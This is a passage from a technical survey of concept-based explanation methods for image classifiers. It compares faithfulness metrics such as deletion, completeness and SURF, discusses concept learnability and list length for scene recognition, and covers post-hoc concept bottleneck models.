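A vaguer explanation can even score higher. If a method merged the first two scene concepts into one that contributes 5.5, the first deletion would reduce the class score to 2.5 and change the prediction. The area over the curve would rise from 0.50 to 0.75, although the explanation would be less specific about the image.

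A lower C-Del on scenes than on objects therefore does not by itself show that a method is less faithful on scenes, because the scene classifier may rely on more concepts. Distinguishing between these explanations would require the individual contributions, or at least the full deletion curves.

### Rankings that are already optimal

C-Del and C-Ins are also weak tests of how well a method ranks its concepts at the penultimate layer, just before a linear head, because Fel and colleagues prove that several importance methods are already optimal there. In their theorem, which concerns the logit of a single class, concept *k* contributes cₖ = sₖ(w · vₖ), the strength of the concept times the dot product of its vector with the class weights. Deleting a concept subtracts exactly its contribution, regardless of which concepts were deleted earlier, so the logit falls fastest when the largest contributions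 are deleted first. For the object above, this gives logits of 8, 2, 1 and 0, while starting with one of the small concepts gives 8, 7, 1 and 0 at best. Any method is optimal if it never ranks a concept below another with a smaller contribution.

Fel and colleagues work out what each importance method computes at this layer:

| Importance method | How it works | Value for concept *k* |
|---|---|---|
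| Gradient × input | multiplies the gradient by the strength | cₖ |
| Occlusion | removes one concept and records the drop | cₖ |
| Integrated gradients | averages gradients while the strengths grow from zero | proportional to cₖ |
| RISE | averages the output over random masks that keep the concept | a constant plus ½cₖ |
| Plain gradient | measures the effect of a tiny step along the concept vector | w · vₖ |
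| VarGrad | measures how much the gradient varies under noise | 0 |

The first four rank the concepts by contribution, so they all get the best possible score. The plain gradient, which TCAV uses, leaves out the concept's strength. It would put a concept with strength 0.1 and a gradient of 10 ahead of one with strength 4 and a gradient of 2, although their contributions are 1 and 8. VarGrad can't rank the concepts here, because the gradient of a linear function is the same everywhere.

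CRAFT and FACE use the total Sobol index, which ignores the sign of a concept's contribution. Ranking concepts by this index gives the optimal removal order if no contribution is negative. Otherwise, a concept that lowers the class logit may be removed too early, which raises the logit.

Fel and colleagues prove a similar result for a third measure, C-μFidelity, which removes random sets of concepts and calculates the correlation between their total importance and the drop in the output. At the penultimate layer, this correlation is always exactly 1 for the same four methods.

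#### What the scores still measure

When the concept vectors and strengths are fixed, the scores can't distinguish between the four optimal methods. A bad ranking can still score worse, and scores can differ between sets of concepts. But as the object and scene examples show, a difference between sets may only reflect how concentrated the evidence is. The theorem holds for any concept vectors, including random ones, so an optimal ranking isn't evidence that the concepts are real.

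The theorem also takes the reconstruction as given. In Fel and colleagues' tests on ten ImageNet classes with a ResNet-50, NMF's reconstructions had a relative error of 0.57. A method can rank the contributions to such a reconstruction perfectly while leaving out much of the activations the head receives.

The removal order that is best for the logit may not be best for accuracy, which also depends on the logits of the other classes. Suppose "floor" and "wall" each add 3 to both the bedroom and living room logits, "bed" adds 2 to the bedroom logit alone, and the living room logit has a constant of 0.5. The model then predicts bedroom, by 8 to 6.5. Removing concepts in order of their contribution to the bedroom logit takes out "floor" and "wall" first, which leaves bedroom ahead by 2 to 0.5. The prediction changes only when "bed" is removed, so the area over the accuracy curve is 0.17. Removing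 "bed" first would change the prediction immediately, with living room ahead by 6.5 to 6, and the area would be 0.83.

Accuracy-based deletion penalises a method that explains why an image scores highly for bedroom rather than why the classifier chose bedroom over living room. This will often happen in scene datasets, where classes share many surfaces and objects.

### Completeness

Completeness asks whether the concepts contain enough information to recover the right class. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced it along with ConceptSHAP, their method for dividing the credit among concepts. They train a small network *g* that turns the concept strengths back into activations, and pass its output through the original classifier head. The score is

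completeness = (accuracy from the concepts − chance) / (accuracy of the classifier − chance)

The completeness score uses the best accuracy that any mapping *g* could reach. In practice, *g* has two layers with 500 hidden units. If a Places365 classifier has an accuracy of 55%, guessing has an accuracy of 0.3%, and predictions from the concepts have an accuracy of 40%, the completeness is (40 − 0.3) / (55 − 0.3), or about 0.73.

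Yeh and colleagues illustrate why a set of individually important concepts may not be enough. In their example, a classifier outputs "yes" if an odd number of concepts are present, and each concept is present in half of the images, independently of the others. Someone who knows all but one of the concepts can only guess the output, so completeness is 0, and adding the last concept raises it to 1. No single concept predicts the output, so a method that looks for simple linear effects may miss them all.

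ConceptSHAP handles such combinations by averaging the gain in completeness from adding a concept over every possible order. For *m* concepts, the importance of concept *i* is

sum over sets *S* without *i* of [(m − |S| − 1)! · |S|! / m!] · [completeness(S with *i*) − completeness(S)]

Suppose "bed" alone has a completeness of 0.8, "pillow" alone has 0.8, and the two together also have 0.8. Whichever concept is added first raises completeness by 0.8 and the second adds nothing, so each gets a share of 0.4 when averaged over the two orders. The shares always add up to the completeness of the whole set. Deleting just one of the two concepts would leave completeness at 0.8, making that concept seem unimportant.

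Yeh and colleagues tested their method on artificial images in which they knew the relevant concepts. Each image had up to 15 kinds of shape, but the labels depended on only five. Participants who saw the image patches closest to each concept identified all five shapes with their method and an average of three with ACE. This is better evidence than most studies have, although it assumes that the network learned the intended rule.

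#### Information and use

A concept can score high on completeness even if the classifier doesn't use it, because completeness measures information, and a classifier may not use all the information in its activations. If pillows almost always appear with beds, "pillow" may be nearly complete for a bedroom classifier that responds only to beds. This problem is likely to matter more for scenes, because the objects in a room tend to occur together.

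*An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) makes the point clearer with a simple case. For one yes-or-no concept and a classifier with two answers, counted as +1 and −1, the main term in the score reduces to

½ + ½ · sum over both values of the concept of |average answer| · (share of images with that value)

This score is the accuracy of guessing the classifier's answer from only whether the concept is present, choosing the more common answer in each case. If the classifier calls 10% of images bedrooms whether or not they contain a plant, "plant" still scores 0.9, because guessing "not a bedroom" every time is right for 90% of images. Using equal numbers of images per class prevents this problem, but a concept the classifier doesn't use would still score well if it usually appeared alongside one the classifier does use.

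Completeness also compares accuracies instead of individual answers. Two classifiers that are each right on 55% of scenes could both be right on as few as 10% of them, so a set of concepts could have a completeness of 1 and still give different answers from the classifier on most images. At 95% accuracy, as on an easy object dataset, the two would have to agree on at least 90% of images. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of faithfulness for a typical Places365 classifier.

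### SURF

Kumar and Ahuja presented SURF (Surrogate Faithfulness) at CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference, as a replacement for both deletion and completeness.

They have two objections to deletion. The first is that nobody knows how to delete a concept cleanly. Setting a concept's strength to zero should remove it entirely without affecting the others, but nothing guarantees this. In the bedroom table from earlier, one exact factorisation assigned the crop of a bed and floor entirely to a "bed with floor" concept. Deleting the separate "bed" concept would leave that crop unchanged, although it shows a bed.

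Deletion can also produce activations unlike any the network gets from real images. A highly non-linear model may respond to them unpredictably, so the change in output may be a poor guide to how it handles normal images. Kumar and Ahuja cite work in which researchers altered a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs to hide its dependence on undesirable features. In principle, one could average over realistic replacements for the deleted concept, but this takes a lot of computation and needs a good model of the data.

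The first objection applies at every layer, but the second is weaker for the tests that Bhusal and colleagues run. A linear head responds predictably to any activations, realistic or not, and deleting a concept changes each logit by exactly that concept's contribution.

#### A simple formula

SURF rebuilds the classifier's logits directly from what the user sees. The explanation for class *i* consists of a few concepts with strengths sᵢₖ and importances αᵢₖ, and the surrogate is

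logit of class *i* ≈ αᵢ₁sᵢ₁ + αᵢ₂sᵢ₂ + … + bᵢ

Kumar and Ahuja argue that a surrogate should be this simple because it stands for the reasoning a person must do to get from the explanation to the output. If connecting the two takes a trained network, the person still doesn't know how the classifier reached its answer. They also require the surrogate to use the importances and to reproduce the outputs for all classes. ConceptSHAP's surrogate meets none of these conditions, since it has about a million learned parameters, uses no importances and counts only the labelled class.

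They make the same complaint about ICE, whose surrogate first reconstructs the activations and then applies the head. It is less convincing there. With a linear head, and with strengths already computed, these two steps combine into a weighted sum:

logit of class *i* ≈ sᵢ₁(wᵢ · vᵢ₁) + sᵢ₂(wᵢ · vᵢ₂) + … + bᵢ

ICE's measure is as simple as SURF, but it takes the correct weights from the classifier, while SURF uses the importances in the explanation and so can detect when they are wrong.

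SURF reports two errors:

logit error = average over images and classes of |y − ŷ|

probability error = average over images of ½ · (sum over classes of |p − q|)

The probability error is the share of probability that would have to move between classes to correct the output, so it lies between 0 and 1. Both errors are useful because each can be close to zero when the other is not. If the surrogate lowers the bedroom logit from 9 to 7 and gets the other 364 classes right, the logit error is only 0.005, but the probabilities of "bedroom" and "living room" swap and the probability error is 0.46. If the surrogate omits a "wall" concept that adds 1.5 to the logits of 100 indoor classes, the logit error is 0.41, but the probability error for a bedroom image is close to zero.

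#### Randomised explanations

No one has a list of correct explanations against which to test a measure. Kumar and Ahuja instead made explanations whose order of faithfulness they knew. The perfect one has a single concept for each class, the direction of the class weights, and its importance is the length of those weights. They then replaced the importances with random numbers, and finally the concept vectors too. The classifier was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on Caltech-101, a collection of 101 mostly object classes. These are averages over ten runs:

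| Explanation | ICE's measure, agreement | ConceptSHAP's measure, agreement | SURF, agreement | SURF, probability error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| perfect | 100% | 9.0% | 100% | 0.000 |
| random importances | 100% | 9.0% | 97.5% | 0.862 |
| fully random | 3.3% | 97.6% | 1.3% | 0.883 |

ICE's measure stays perfect when the importances are random, because it doesn't use them. It does detect random vectors, so it can test the concepts but not the whole explanation. ConceptSHAP's measure ranks the explanations backwards, with 97.6% agreement for a fully random explanation and 9.0% for the perfect one. A second version, trained to match logits instead of probabilities, stayed at about 6% throughout.

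The 9.0% must come from a failure of training, because a mapping that reproduces the perfect explanation's logits almost certainly exists, and completeness is supposed to use the best mapping. Kumar and Ahuja also change the original measure by giving the learned network only one class's concepts at a time, while Yeh and colleagues give it all the concepts together. But the original measure might also give bad concepts a high score, since 101 random directions together retain a lot of information about the activations. The basic problem is that a flexible network can make up for bad concepts.

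SURF gives the expected order, though this is partly by design. The perfect explanation has exactly the form of SURF's surrogate, so its error has to be zero, and passing the check is a minimum requirement. The row for random importances is more informative. The top class is right 97.5% of the time, yet the probability error is 0.862, which shows that agreement on the top class can hide an otherwise useless output.

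#### The benchmark on Caltech-101

Kumar and Ahuja then scored seven existing methods on the same ResNet-50, with five concepts per class, and repeated the comparison on two older networks, VGG11 and InceptionV3. CDISCO finds concept vectors by singular value decomposition, another way of factorising a table.

| Method | Agreement | Logit error | Probability error | Probability error, VGG11 | Probability error, InceptionV3 |
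|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.936 | 0.847 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 3.28 | 0.882 | 0.884 | 0.754 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 3.19 | 0.878 | 0.844 | 0.652 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 3.33 | 0.628 | 0.616 | 0.595 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 2.60 | 0.426 | 0.738 | 0.327 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 1.97 | 0.384 | – | – |
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 1.04 | 0.195 | 0.567 | 0.226 |

Sparse autoencoders do best on all three networks, but even at their lowest error, almost a fifth of the probability is on the wrong classes. On a separate face-attribute task, MCD has a lower logit error than the sparse autoencoder (2.83 against 3.16).

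Faithfulness scores depend heavily on the network. With the same images, changing the network raises MCD's probability error from 0.327 to 0.738, and CRAFT's agreement drops from 90.6% on ResNet-50 to 8.4% on InceptionV3. A study that changes both the dataset and the network between objects and scenes therefore can't show that the dataset caused a change in scores.

#### Why the errors are so large

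Kumar and Ahuja's main explanation is that most of these methods find concepts separately for each class. The concepts for "zebra" come only from zebra images, but SURF also uses them to calculate the zebra logit for a photograph of a piano, which they can't reproduce well. The sparse autoencoder learned one set of 505 concepts from all the classes, which fits this explanation. But ConceptSHAP also finds its concepts across classes and did almost as badly as random explanations, so sharing concepts is evidently not enough to do well.

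They also point out that most of the methods don't try to make the contributions add up to the logits. MCD's contributions add up only when its leftover subspace is included. SURF excludes that subspace because nobody can show it to a user as a concept.

The units of the importances may be a further reason for CRAFT's large error. CRAFT's importances are Sobol indices and ICE's are TCAV scores. Both lie between 0 and 1, and neither was meant to be multiplied by concept strengths to give logits. For MCD and HU-MCD, Kumar and Ahuja used the agreement between each concept vector and the class weights, which is in the right units. If CRAFT's rebuilt logits are all too small, its probabilities will be nearly equal across the classes. That would explain how it can pick the right class so often and still have an error close to that of random explanations. But rescaling the logits would probably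 not be enough to make CRAFT faithful, because the rank correlation between the surrogate's logits and the classifier's, which ignores overall scale, was only 0.07 for CRAFT, compared with 0.37 for the sparse autoencoder.

CRAFT, ICE and similar methods were built to explain one class. A user who asks why a classifier labelled a photograph as a zebra doesn't need the zebra concepts to work on pianos. SURF's overall error therefore doesn't show that CRAFT explains the zebra logit wrongly on zebra images. A fairer test of that would measure the error in this one logit on those images alone.

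The defence fails if the user wants to know why the classifier chose one class over another, because the explanation must then also account for the logits of the other plausible classes. There may be few of these for a zebra, but a bedroom could also be mistaken for a hotel room, a dormitory or a living room.

A middle option is to reconstruct a bedroom image's activations from the bedroom concepts and have the head calculate the logits of all the rival classes from the reconstruction. CRAFT looks much better with this approach. Its KL divergence of 0.240 on ImageNet means that its average probability error is at most 0.35, by Pinsker's inequality. That figure comes from a different network and dataset, with 25 concepts per class, so it isn't directly comparable with 0.878, but it suggests that how faithful CRAFT appears depends heavily on the surrogate.

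#### What SURF leaves untested

The benchmark includes no scene dataset, so it can't show whether the ranking of methods would hold on Places365. Class-specific concepts might be less of a problem with similar rooms, since concepts found in bedrooms should fit a hotel room better than zebra concepts fit a piano. But the gaps between the logits of similar rooms are small, so the same errors might be more likely to change the predicted class.

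It also omits FACE. Bhusal and colleagues report a mean total change in probability of 0.532 for FACE on ImageNet at one setting. Half of that, 0.27, is in the same units as SURF's probability error, but it comes from reconstruction. Like CRAFT, FACE uses class-specific concepts and Sobol indices, so it would probably do much worse under SURF's formula.

SURF covers only the last layer, where the step from activations to logits is linear. CRAFT's sub-concepts come from earlier layers, so no weighted sum of their strengths can be expected to give the logits. For those layers, users still have to rely on deletion or a learned surrogate. Kumar and Ahuja's warning about unrealistic activations also matters more there, because the altered activations pass through several non-linear layers before reaching the output.

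## Choosing which concepts to show and how many

An explanation's faithfulness also depends on which concepts it may use and how many it includes. Researchers often default to the concepts labeled in the probe dataset and the number used in an earlier paper. The limited evidence from scene classifiers supports neither default.

### Concepts that are harder to recognise than the scene

Explaining a "bathroom" prediction by the concept "toilet" suggests that the classifier detects a toilet and treats it as evidence for a bathroom. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that such an explanation makes sense only if toilets are easier to recognise than bathrooms. They call this learnability, meaning how well a simple model can learn to detect something from a network's activations.

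To measure it, they ran labelled images from Broden through a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and fitted a linear detector for each concept. For the scene classes, they used the Places365 classifier's scores. They evaluated both by average precision (AP). Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct, and AP averages it over different thresholds. Because precision is lower for rarer things, they calculated it as if every concept and every class appeared in one image out of 365. The median AP was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes.

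They then checked whether explanations at least pick the easier concepts. They used Interpretable Basis Decomposition (IBD), which writes a prediction as a weighted sum of concept vectors plus a remainder, and took the five most important concepts for each of ten random scene classes. These are half of the classes, with AP in per cent:

| Scene class | AP of the class | Most important concepts and their AP |
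|---|---|---|
| bathroom | 43.3 | toilet 39.9, shower 18.8, countertop 12.6, bathtub 11.1, screen door 9.6 |
| kitchen | 33.9 | work surface 24.8, stove 18.2, cabinet 10.3, refrigerator 8.8, doorframe 2.8 |
| art gallery | 27.4 | binder 42.6, drawing 10.8, painting 10.5, frame 2.5, sculpture 0.7 |
| indoor store | 20.4 | shanties 72.5, patty 18.5, bookcase 13.5, shelf 4.2, cup 1.3 |
| water park | 38.3 | roller coaster 73.0, hot tub 59.1, playground 44.9, ride 38.0, swimming pool 36.7 |

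All ten classes had at least one concept that was harder to learn than the class. Of the 50 concepts, 36 were harder.

#### Does this count against the explanation?

If a classifier recognised bathrooms only by detecting toilets, its mistakes in detecting toilets would cause mistakes in recognising bathrooms. A classifier that is much better at recognising bathrooms than toilets must be using something else, and "toilet" may be in the explanation only because toilets and bathrooms occur together. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that learnability is a necessary but not sufficient condition for a correct explanation.

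Several weak clues can add up to a reliable answer, so "necessary" is too strong. If five independent clues are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote among them is right 84% of the time. A classifier could combine faint evidence of a toilet, a shower and a countertop in the same way, and recognise a bathroom better than it recognises any of the objects in it. The gain would be smaller in a real bathroom, where the clues aren't independent, but it is most likely in a scene class made up of many objects.

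The low AP figures also make common objects look much harder to detect than they are in practice, because they are calculated at the same low base rate for every concept and class. This is a fair way to compare concepts with classes, but it lowers the precision for common objects. Suppose a detector finds 80% of the beds and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other images. Its precision is 95% if a fifth of the images contain beds, but 18% if only one image in 365 does. In the TCAV comparison, linear detectors of common concepts had an average AUC of 92% on ADE20K.

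The training conditions differed too. Places365 has almost 5,000 training images per class, and the classifier adjusted all its layers to them. The concept detectors used fixed activations, and a concept needed only slightly more than ten examples to be included. "Screen door" may be hard to learn mainly because few of the images show one. Training scene detectors on the same fixed activations, with equally few examples, would show how much of the gap between 7.6% and 37.5% is due to these differences.

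Ramaswamy and colleagues tried activations from a Places365 network as well as an ImageNet one and found no significant difference. This largely answers the objection that a scene classifier could detect a concept that an object classifier misses, though they give no figures for the comparison. However, a linear detector at the end of the network could still miss a toilet that earlier layers detect, so the toilet might influence the decision without being recoverable from the activations that reach the classifier head.

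Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. In their own examples, this rule would leave no explanation for bathrooms or kitchens. It would keep "binder" for art galleries but drop "painting", and it would explain an indoor store by "shanties" alone. It is therefore better to warn users that a concept is hard to learn than to remove it. An explanation can list "screen door" with its AP of 9.6%, and the user can cover the screen doors in some bathroom images to see whether the bathroom score falls.

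### Labelled objects and detected objects

The sparse linear fit takes its concepts from human labels, so it assumes that every object in the image is available to the classifier. Daniels and Metaxas (2022), in *A Dynamic Data Driven Approach for Explainable Scene Understanding*, measured how much that assumption matters. They cut panoramas of 14 kinds of indoor scene, such as kitchens, offices and churches, into eight views each. They trained linear models to recognise the scene from a list of the objects present, taken either from human labels or from a ResNet-18's predictions. For comparison, they trained another ResNet-18 to classify the scenes directly from the images.

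| Input to the scene model | Accuracy, one view | Accuracy, eight views |
|---|---|---|
| objects labelled by people | 65.4% | 79.3% |
| objects predicted by a network | 47.3% | 56.4% |
| the image itself | 50.4% | 58.6% |

Replacing the labels with predictions lowered the score by 18 points on single views and 23 on all eight. The labelled objects also gave better results than the network that took the images as input, so the labels contain information that this network failed to extract. An explanation fitted to human labels can therefore attribute a classifier's output to an object, such as a small lamp, that the classifier never detected.

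The size of the drop is specific to this dataset, which had only 280 training scenes and 201 kinds of object, some appearing in as few as five images. Daniels and Metaxas found that their network could not recognise most of the objects accurately. A network trained on more examples would presumably show a smaller drop.

To remedy this, they use groups of objects that often occur together, which they call scenarios, such as mirror, sink, soap, soap bar, towel and towel rack. They find the groups by factorising a table of objects and images, much as in NMF, but push the entries of both smaller tables towards 0 or 1. A network can recognise such a group even when it misses some of the objects. With 30 predicted groups, accuracy was 47.6% on single views and 60.7% on all eight. The single-view result is practically the same as with predicted objects, and the improvement on eight views is 6 of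 the 140 test scenes.

The groups are easier to recognise but less specific, since readers can't tell from a high score for the bathroom group whether the network responded to the sink or the towels. Daniels and Metaxas also asked 15 people to identify scenes from only the most influential groups, and the most common answer was right for 49 of 50 scenes. This is good evidence that the explanations are plausible but weaker evidence that they are faithful, because the test used only scenes that the model had classified correctly, and the three wrong options were random.

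### How many concepts people can use

Label-based methods have used very long vocabularies. Network Dissection uses all 1,197 Broden concepts, and IBD uses 660. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how many concepts people can cope with in a study of 125 crowd workers. Participants saw scene photographs with one list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked which were present. An interface used the marks to calculate explanation scores for four possible scene classes, and the participants then guessed which class the model had predicted. Another group saw ten example images for each class instead of concepts.

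| Explanation | Participants | Concepts recognised | Accuracy | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 25 | 71.7% ± 27.7 | 64.8% ± 23.9 | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 25 | 61.0% ± 28.5 | 63.2% ± 26.9 | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 56.8% ± 24.9 | 63.6% ± 22.2 | 46.2 s |
| example images | 25 | – | 60.0% ± 30.2 | 11.6 s |

The figures after the ± signs are large standard deviations. If they describe variation between participants, the 4.8-point advantage of 8 concepts over example images has a 95% range of about −10 to +20 points, so the study doesn't show whether concepts help. The fall in recognition from 8 to 32 concepts is better supported, with a range of about 2 to 28 points. The number of concepts may not be the only cause, since a longer list may also contain more obscure ones.

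Ramaswamy and colleagues calculated the accuracy figures for concepts by taking the class with the highest explanation score, based on the concepts each participant had marked. The figure for example images can only come from participants' own guesses, so the two are not quite the same measure. They also used only images for which the explanation gives the model's answer when every concept is marked correctly, so someone with perfect recognition would have scored 100%. Mistakes in recognising eight concepts lowered this to 65%.

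Accuracy hardly changed between 8 and 32 concepts, although people recognised a smaller share of the concepts in longer lists, apparently because the extra concepts compensated for the extra mistakes. Ramaswamy and colleagues describe 32 as an upper bound, but no group worked with a longer list, so the limit rests mainly on what people said they preferred. Participants saw how many of the model's predictions an explanation with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts would get right, and chose one. Of these participants, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% chose 64. Most participants knew little about machine learning, and Ramaswamy and colleagues note that developers who are debugging a model may accept a longer list.

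### Simpler explanations fit less well

The number of concepts is only one aspect of simplicity. *UFO* (Understandability and Faithfulness Objectives; Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) kept the number fixed and varied the form in which concepts enter the explanation. Its simplest explanations use yes-or-no labels, such as whether a bed is present. Others use the probability that a bed is present, or a score that can take any value. A linear formula predicts the classifier's output from the concepts. The user can fit the formula to the scores of all classes or only to the predicted class.

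They applied this to a Places365 network in three versions: one that separates indoor from outdoor scenes, one with 16 broad groups, and the full 365 classes, of which they explained 20. The explanations had 16 concepts for the two-class version and 32 for the others. The table gives the average distance between the outputs of the explanation and those of the model, so lower is better:

| Model | All scores, yes-or-no labels | All scores, unrestricted | Predicted class, yes-or-no labels | Predicted class, unrestricted |
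|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 classes | 4.20 | 0.93 | 7.13 | 15.08 |
| 16 classes | 2.95 | 1.26 | 12.59 | 9.81 |
| 365 classes | 4.12 | 2.20 | 60.43 | 23.80 |

When the formula was fitted to all scores, replacing unrestricted scores with yes-or-no labels made the fit worse for all three models. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations become less faithful as they become easier to understand, but some results don't follow this pattern. With probabilities, the intended middle option, the distance for the two-class model was 6.79, worse than with yes-or-no labels. When the formula was fitted only to the predicted class, the unrestricted scores did worst for the two-class model.

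The last two columns are hard to interpret. Two sets of probabilities can't be more than about 1.4 apart on this measure, so the distances must be between unnormalised class scores. If an explanation is fitted only to the predicted class, doubling all its scores would increase the distance without changing which class it predicts. The rows aren't comparable with each other either, because the distance grows with the number of classes and depends on the scale of each model's scores.

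Even the clear result in the first two columns needs qualifying, because some of the better fit may come from information that the name "bed" doesn't describe. An unrestricted "bed" score is a weighted sum of activations, and the researchers point out that it can carry information about other things, including concepts that nobody labelled. A yes-or-no label can't carry this extra information, but using one assumes perfect recognition, as in the experiment with labelled objects.

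The choice of form and target also changed which concepts appeared. With yes-or-no labels, the three largest weights for "bedroom" were for bed, building (negative) and pillow when the formula matched the scores for all classes, but for cap, buffet and saucepan when it matched only the predicted class. With unrestricted scores and all classes matched, they were for wardrobe, pitcher and flag. Any two settings typically shared one of their ten most important concepts for a class.

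Two features of the method probably add to this disagreement. UFO selects a single list of 32 concepts for all 20 scenes, so it may have to explain a bedroom partly with concepts chosen for a street or a kitchen. The researchers also removed correlated concepts separately for each form before fitting, and a concept missing from one vocabulary can't appear in both explanations.

### How many concepts a method needs

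Discovery methods face a different limit because they need enough concept vectors to reproduce the activations. Bhusal and colleagues ran FACE with between 5 and 50 concepts per class. On ImageNet and COCO, insertion and deletion scores rose sharply up to 25 concepts and then levelled off. They used 25 in their other experiments, the same number as in CRAFT.

Part of this curve's shape comes from how the scores are defined. The maximum possible C-Del depends on the number of concepts. It rises by 0.13 between 5 and 25 concepts but by only 0.02 between 25 and 50, the same pattern that Bhusal and colleagues observed. C-Ins behaves similarly. If restoring a single concept brings back full accuracy, the area under the curve is 0.90 with 5 concepts and 0.98 with 25. Dividing each score by its maximum would show how much of the improvement is real.

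They also report that importance, measured by the Gini index, becomes more concentrated in a few concepts as the total grows. The index is 0 if all concepts are equally important, and its maximum with r concepts is 1 − 1/r. That maximum is 0.80 with 5 concepts, 0.96 with 25 and 0.98 with 50, so the index too can rise more between 5 and 25 concepts than between 25 and 50. None of these experiments included a scene dataset, and a class such as bedroom may need more or fewer than 25 concepts. On ImageNet, LAD's deletion score was still rising between 25 and 50.

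Kumar and Ahuja object that earlier work sets the number of concepts arbitrarily, and propose choosing it by the SURF error, which compares the classifier's logits with a weighted sum of the concepts shown. This error doesn't automatically fall as the list grows, so a user can stop adding concepts once it stops falling. Suppose a bed contributes 6 to the bedroom logit, and a method measures the strength of each concept separately. If a longer list includes a second, nearly identical "bed" concept, the weighted sum counts the bed twice and gives 12 instead of 6.

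#### Two or three concepts per scene

One early method ended up with far fewer concepts on scenes. Kumar, Sehgal and colleagues (2020) attached a small network, the Model Agnostic Concept Extractor (*MACE*), to a trained classifier, between its last convolutional layer and the layers that make the decision. For each class, MACE learns several concept maps, each a weighted combination of the classifier's activation maps. Training pushes each concept to look similar across images of the class and to differ from the other concepts. MACE also estimates how much each concept raises or lowers the class probability.

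Kumar and colleagues looked for ten concepts in each of ten Places365 classes and then removed those that seemed meaningless, which left only two or three useful concepts per class. They suggest that the ten classes may have been so different from each other that the classifier didn't need many concepts to separate them. This is plausible, as the classifier was 93.1% accurate on them. If so, the result wouldn't apply to the full set of 365 classes, many of which are alike.

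The rules for removing concepts may be another explanation. MACE drops a concept if more than five of the ten images in which it matters most belong to other classes, if it supports its class in a large part of the test images, or if it covers almost the whole picture. The first two rules could easily remove a "floor" concept, and the last could remove a concept for the light or layout of a room. These rules make sense for animals, since a useful concept for a fox should be a part of the fox, but for scenes they may remove much of what the classifier uses. The number of concepts each rule removed would help to decide between the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report it.

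#### Concepts computed and concepts shown

A method doesn't have to show every concept it computes. FACE can factorise the activations into 25 concepts and display the top five, which is well within the number people in the study preferred. But C-Ins, C-Del and reconstruction error describe the full set of 25, and the five it displays can be much less faithful.

Suppose that, for the bedroom image with logits of 9 for "bedroom" and 8 for "living room", the five concepts that contribute most to the bedroom logit are bed, floor, wall, ceiling and window. The bed puts "bedroom" 3 points ahead, and the other four add equally to both classes. The remaining 20 concepts, including a sofa and a coffee table, together favour "living room" by 2 points. Someone who sees only the top five would think that "bedroom" led by 3 points, which would give it a probability of 95% between the two classes. It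 actually led by 1 point, which gives 73%. Adding one line for the combined effect of all the other concepts would correct this.

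## Replacing the classifier with a concept bottleneck

If concepts explain only part of the evidence a classifier uses, one can train a concept bottleneck model to replace it. This model first gives an image a score for each concept, such as "bed" or "window", and then predicts the class from those scores alone. If the second step is a weighted sum, the contributions of the concepts add up exactly to the logit.

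Replacing the classifier with a concept bottleneck makes sense when no classifier is in use yet, or when people need to correct its decisions. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) points out that finding a concept in an ordinary network's activations doesn't show how to change that concept alone. In a bottleneck, a user can overwrite a concept's score. The label-free bottleneck of Oikarinen and colleagues classified an ImageNet photograph of a strainer as a poke bonnet, a type of hat. Changing the score for "a hat" from 2.70 to 0 corrected the prediction. They also changed ten weights in the final layer by hand, which corrected the predictions for 38 validation images but made 17 correct predictions wrong.

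Like FaCT, a bottleneck is a new model, so its explanations don't describe a classifier that is already in use.

### From activations to concepts to classes

A post-hoc bottleneck keeps an existing encoder frozen and replaces only the classifier head. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, build one (called PCBM) in two steps. First they learn a vector *c* for each concept as in TCAV, from 50 images with the concept and 50 without. The score of the concept in an image with activations *a* is

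score = (a · c) / ‖c‖²

The concept projection is the matrix of concept vectors that turns activations into concept scores. The second step keeps this projection fixed and trains a linear layer to predict the class from the scores. A sparsity penalty makes each class depend on only a few concepts.

Suppose a bedroom photograph has the activations (4, 2, 1), and the concept vectors are (1, 0, 1) for "bed" and (0, 2, 0) for "window". The concept scores are 5/2 = 2.5 for "bed" and 4/4 = 1 for "window". If the bedroom weights are 1.2 and 0.2, "bed" contributes 3.0 to the bedroom logit and "window" contributes 0.2.

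A photograph with the activations (5, 2, 0) would get the same two scores, so the bottleneck has to treat the two images alike, although the original classifier doesn't. If the difference between the first and third activations tracks wall colour, the original head can use that information but the bottleneck cannot. An explanation of the bottleneck would then be exact but still miss what the original classifier relied on.

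Losing information in this way can reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, Yuksekgonul and colleagues' original model was 70.1% accurate and the bottleneck 52.0%. Their hybrid version, PCBM-h, reached 68.0% by adding a second linear layer that runs directly from the activations to the logits. The added layer must have changed the answer on at least 16% of the images, and no concept explains those changes. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes this kind of shortcut as trading faithfulness to the bottleneck for accuracy.

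### Where the concept labels come from

PCBM takes its concept labels from a probe dataset. For CIFAR-100, Yuksekgonul and colleagues used 170 concepts from Broden, so they learned the concept vectors from Broden images and the class weights from CIFAR-100 images. If the encoder is CLIP, a user can skip the labelled images and use CLIP's text vector for a concept's name, such as "bed", as the concept vector.

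Label-free bottlenecks (LF-CBM) work with any encoder. Oikarinen and colleagues use CLIP to score how well each of the classifier's training images matches each concept phrase. They then train the projection so that its scores for a concept follow CLIP's across the images, with extra emphasis on the strongest matches. They drop any concept whose scores still agree poorly with CLIP's on validation images.

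Crowd workers also rated whether each of the 4,505 concept names in the ImageNet model fitted the ten images with the highest scores for that concept. About 76% of the ratings were "agree" or "strongly agree", compared with 65% for named units of the original network. This is good evidence that the names fit the highest-scoring images, but it doesn't show whether the scores are right for ordinary images.

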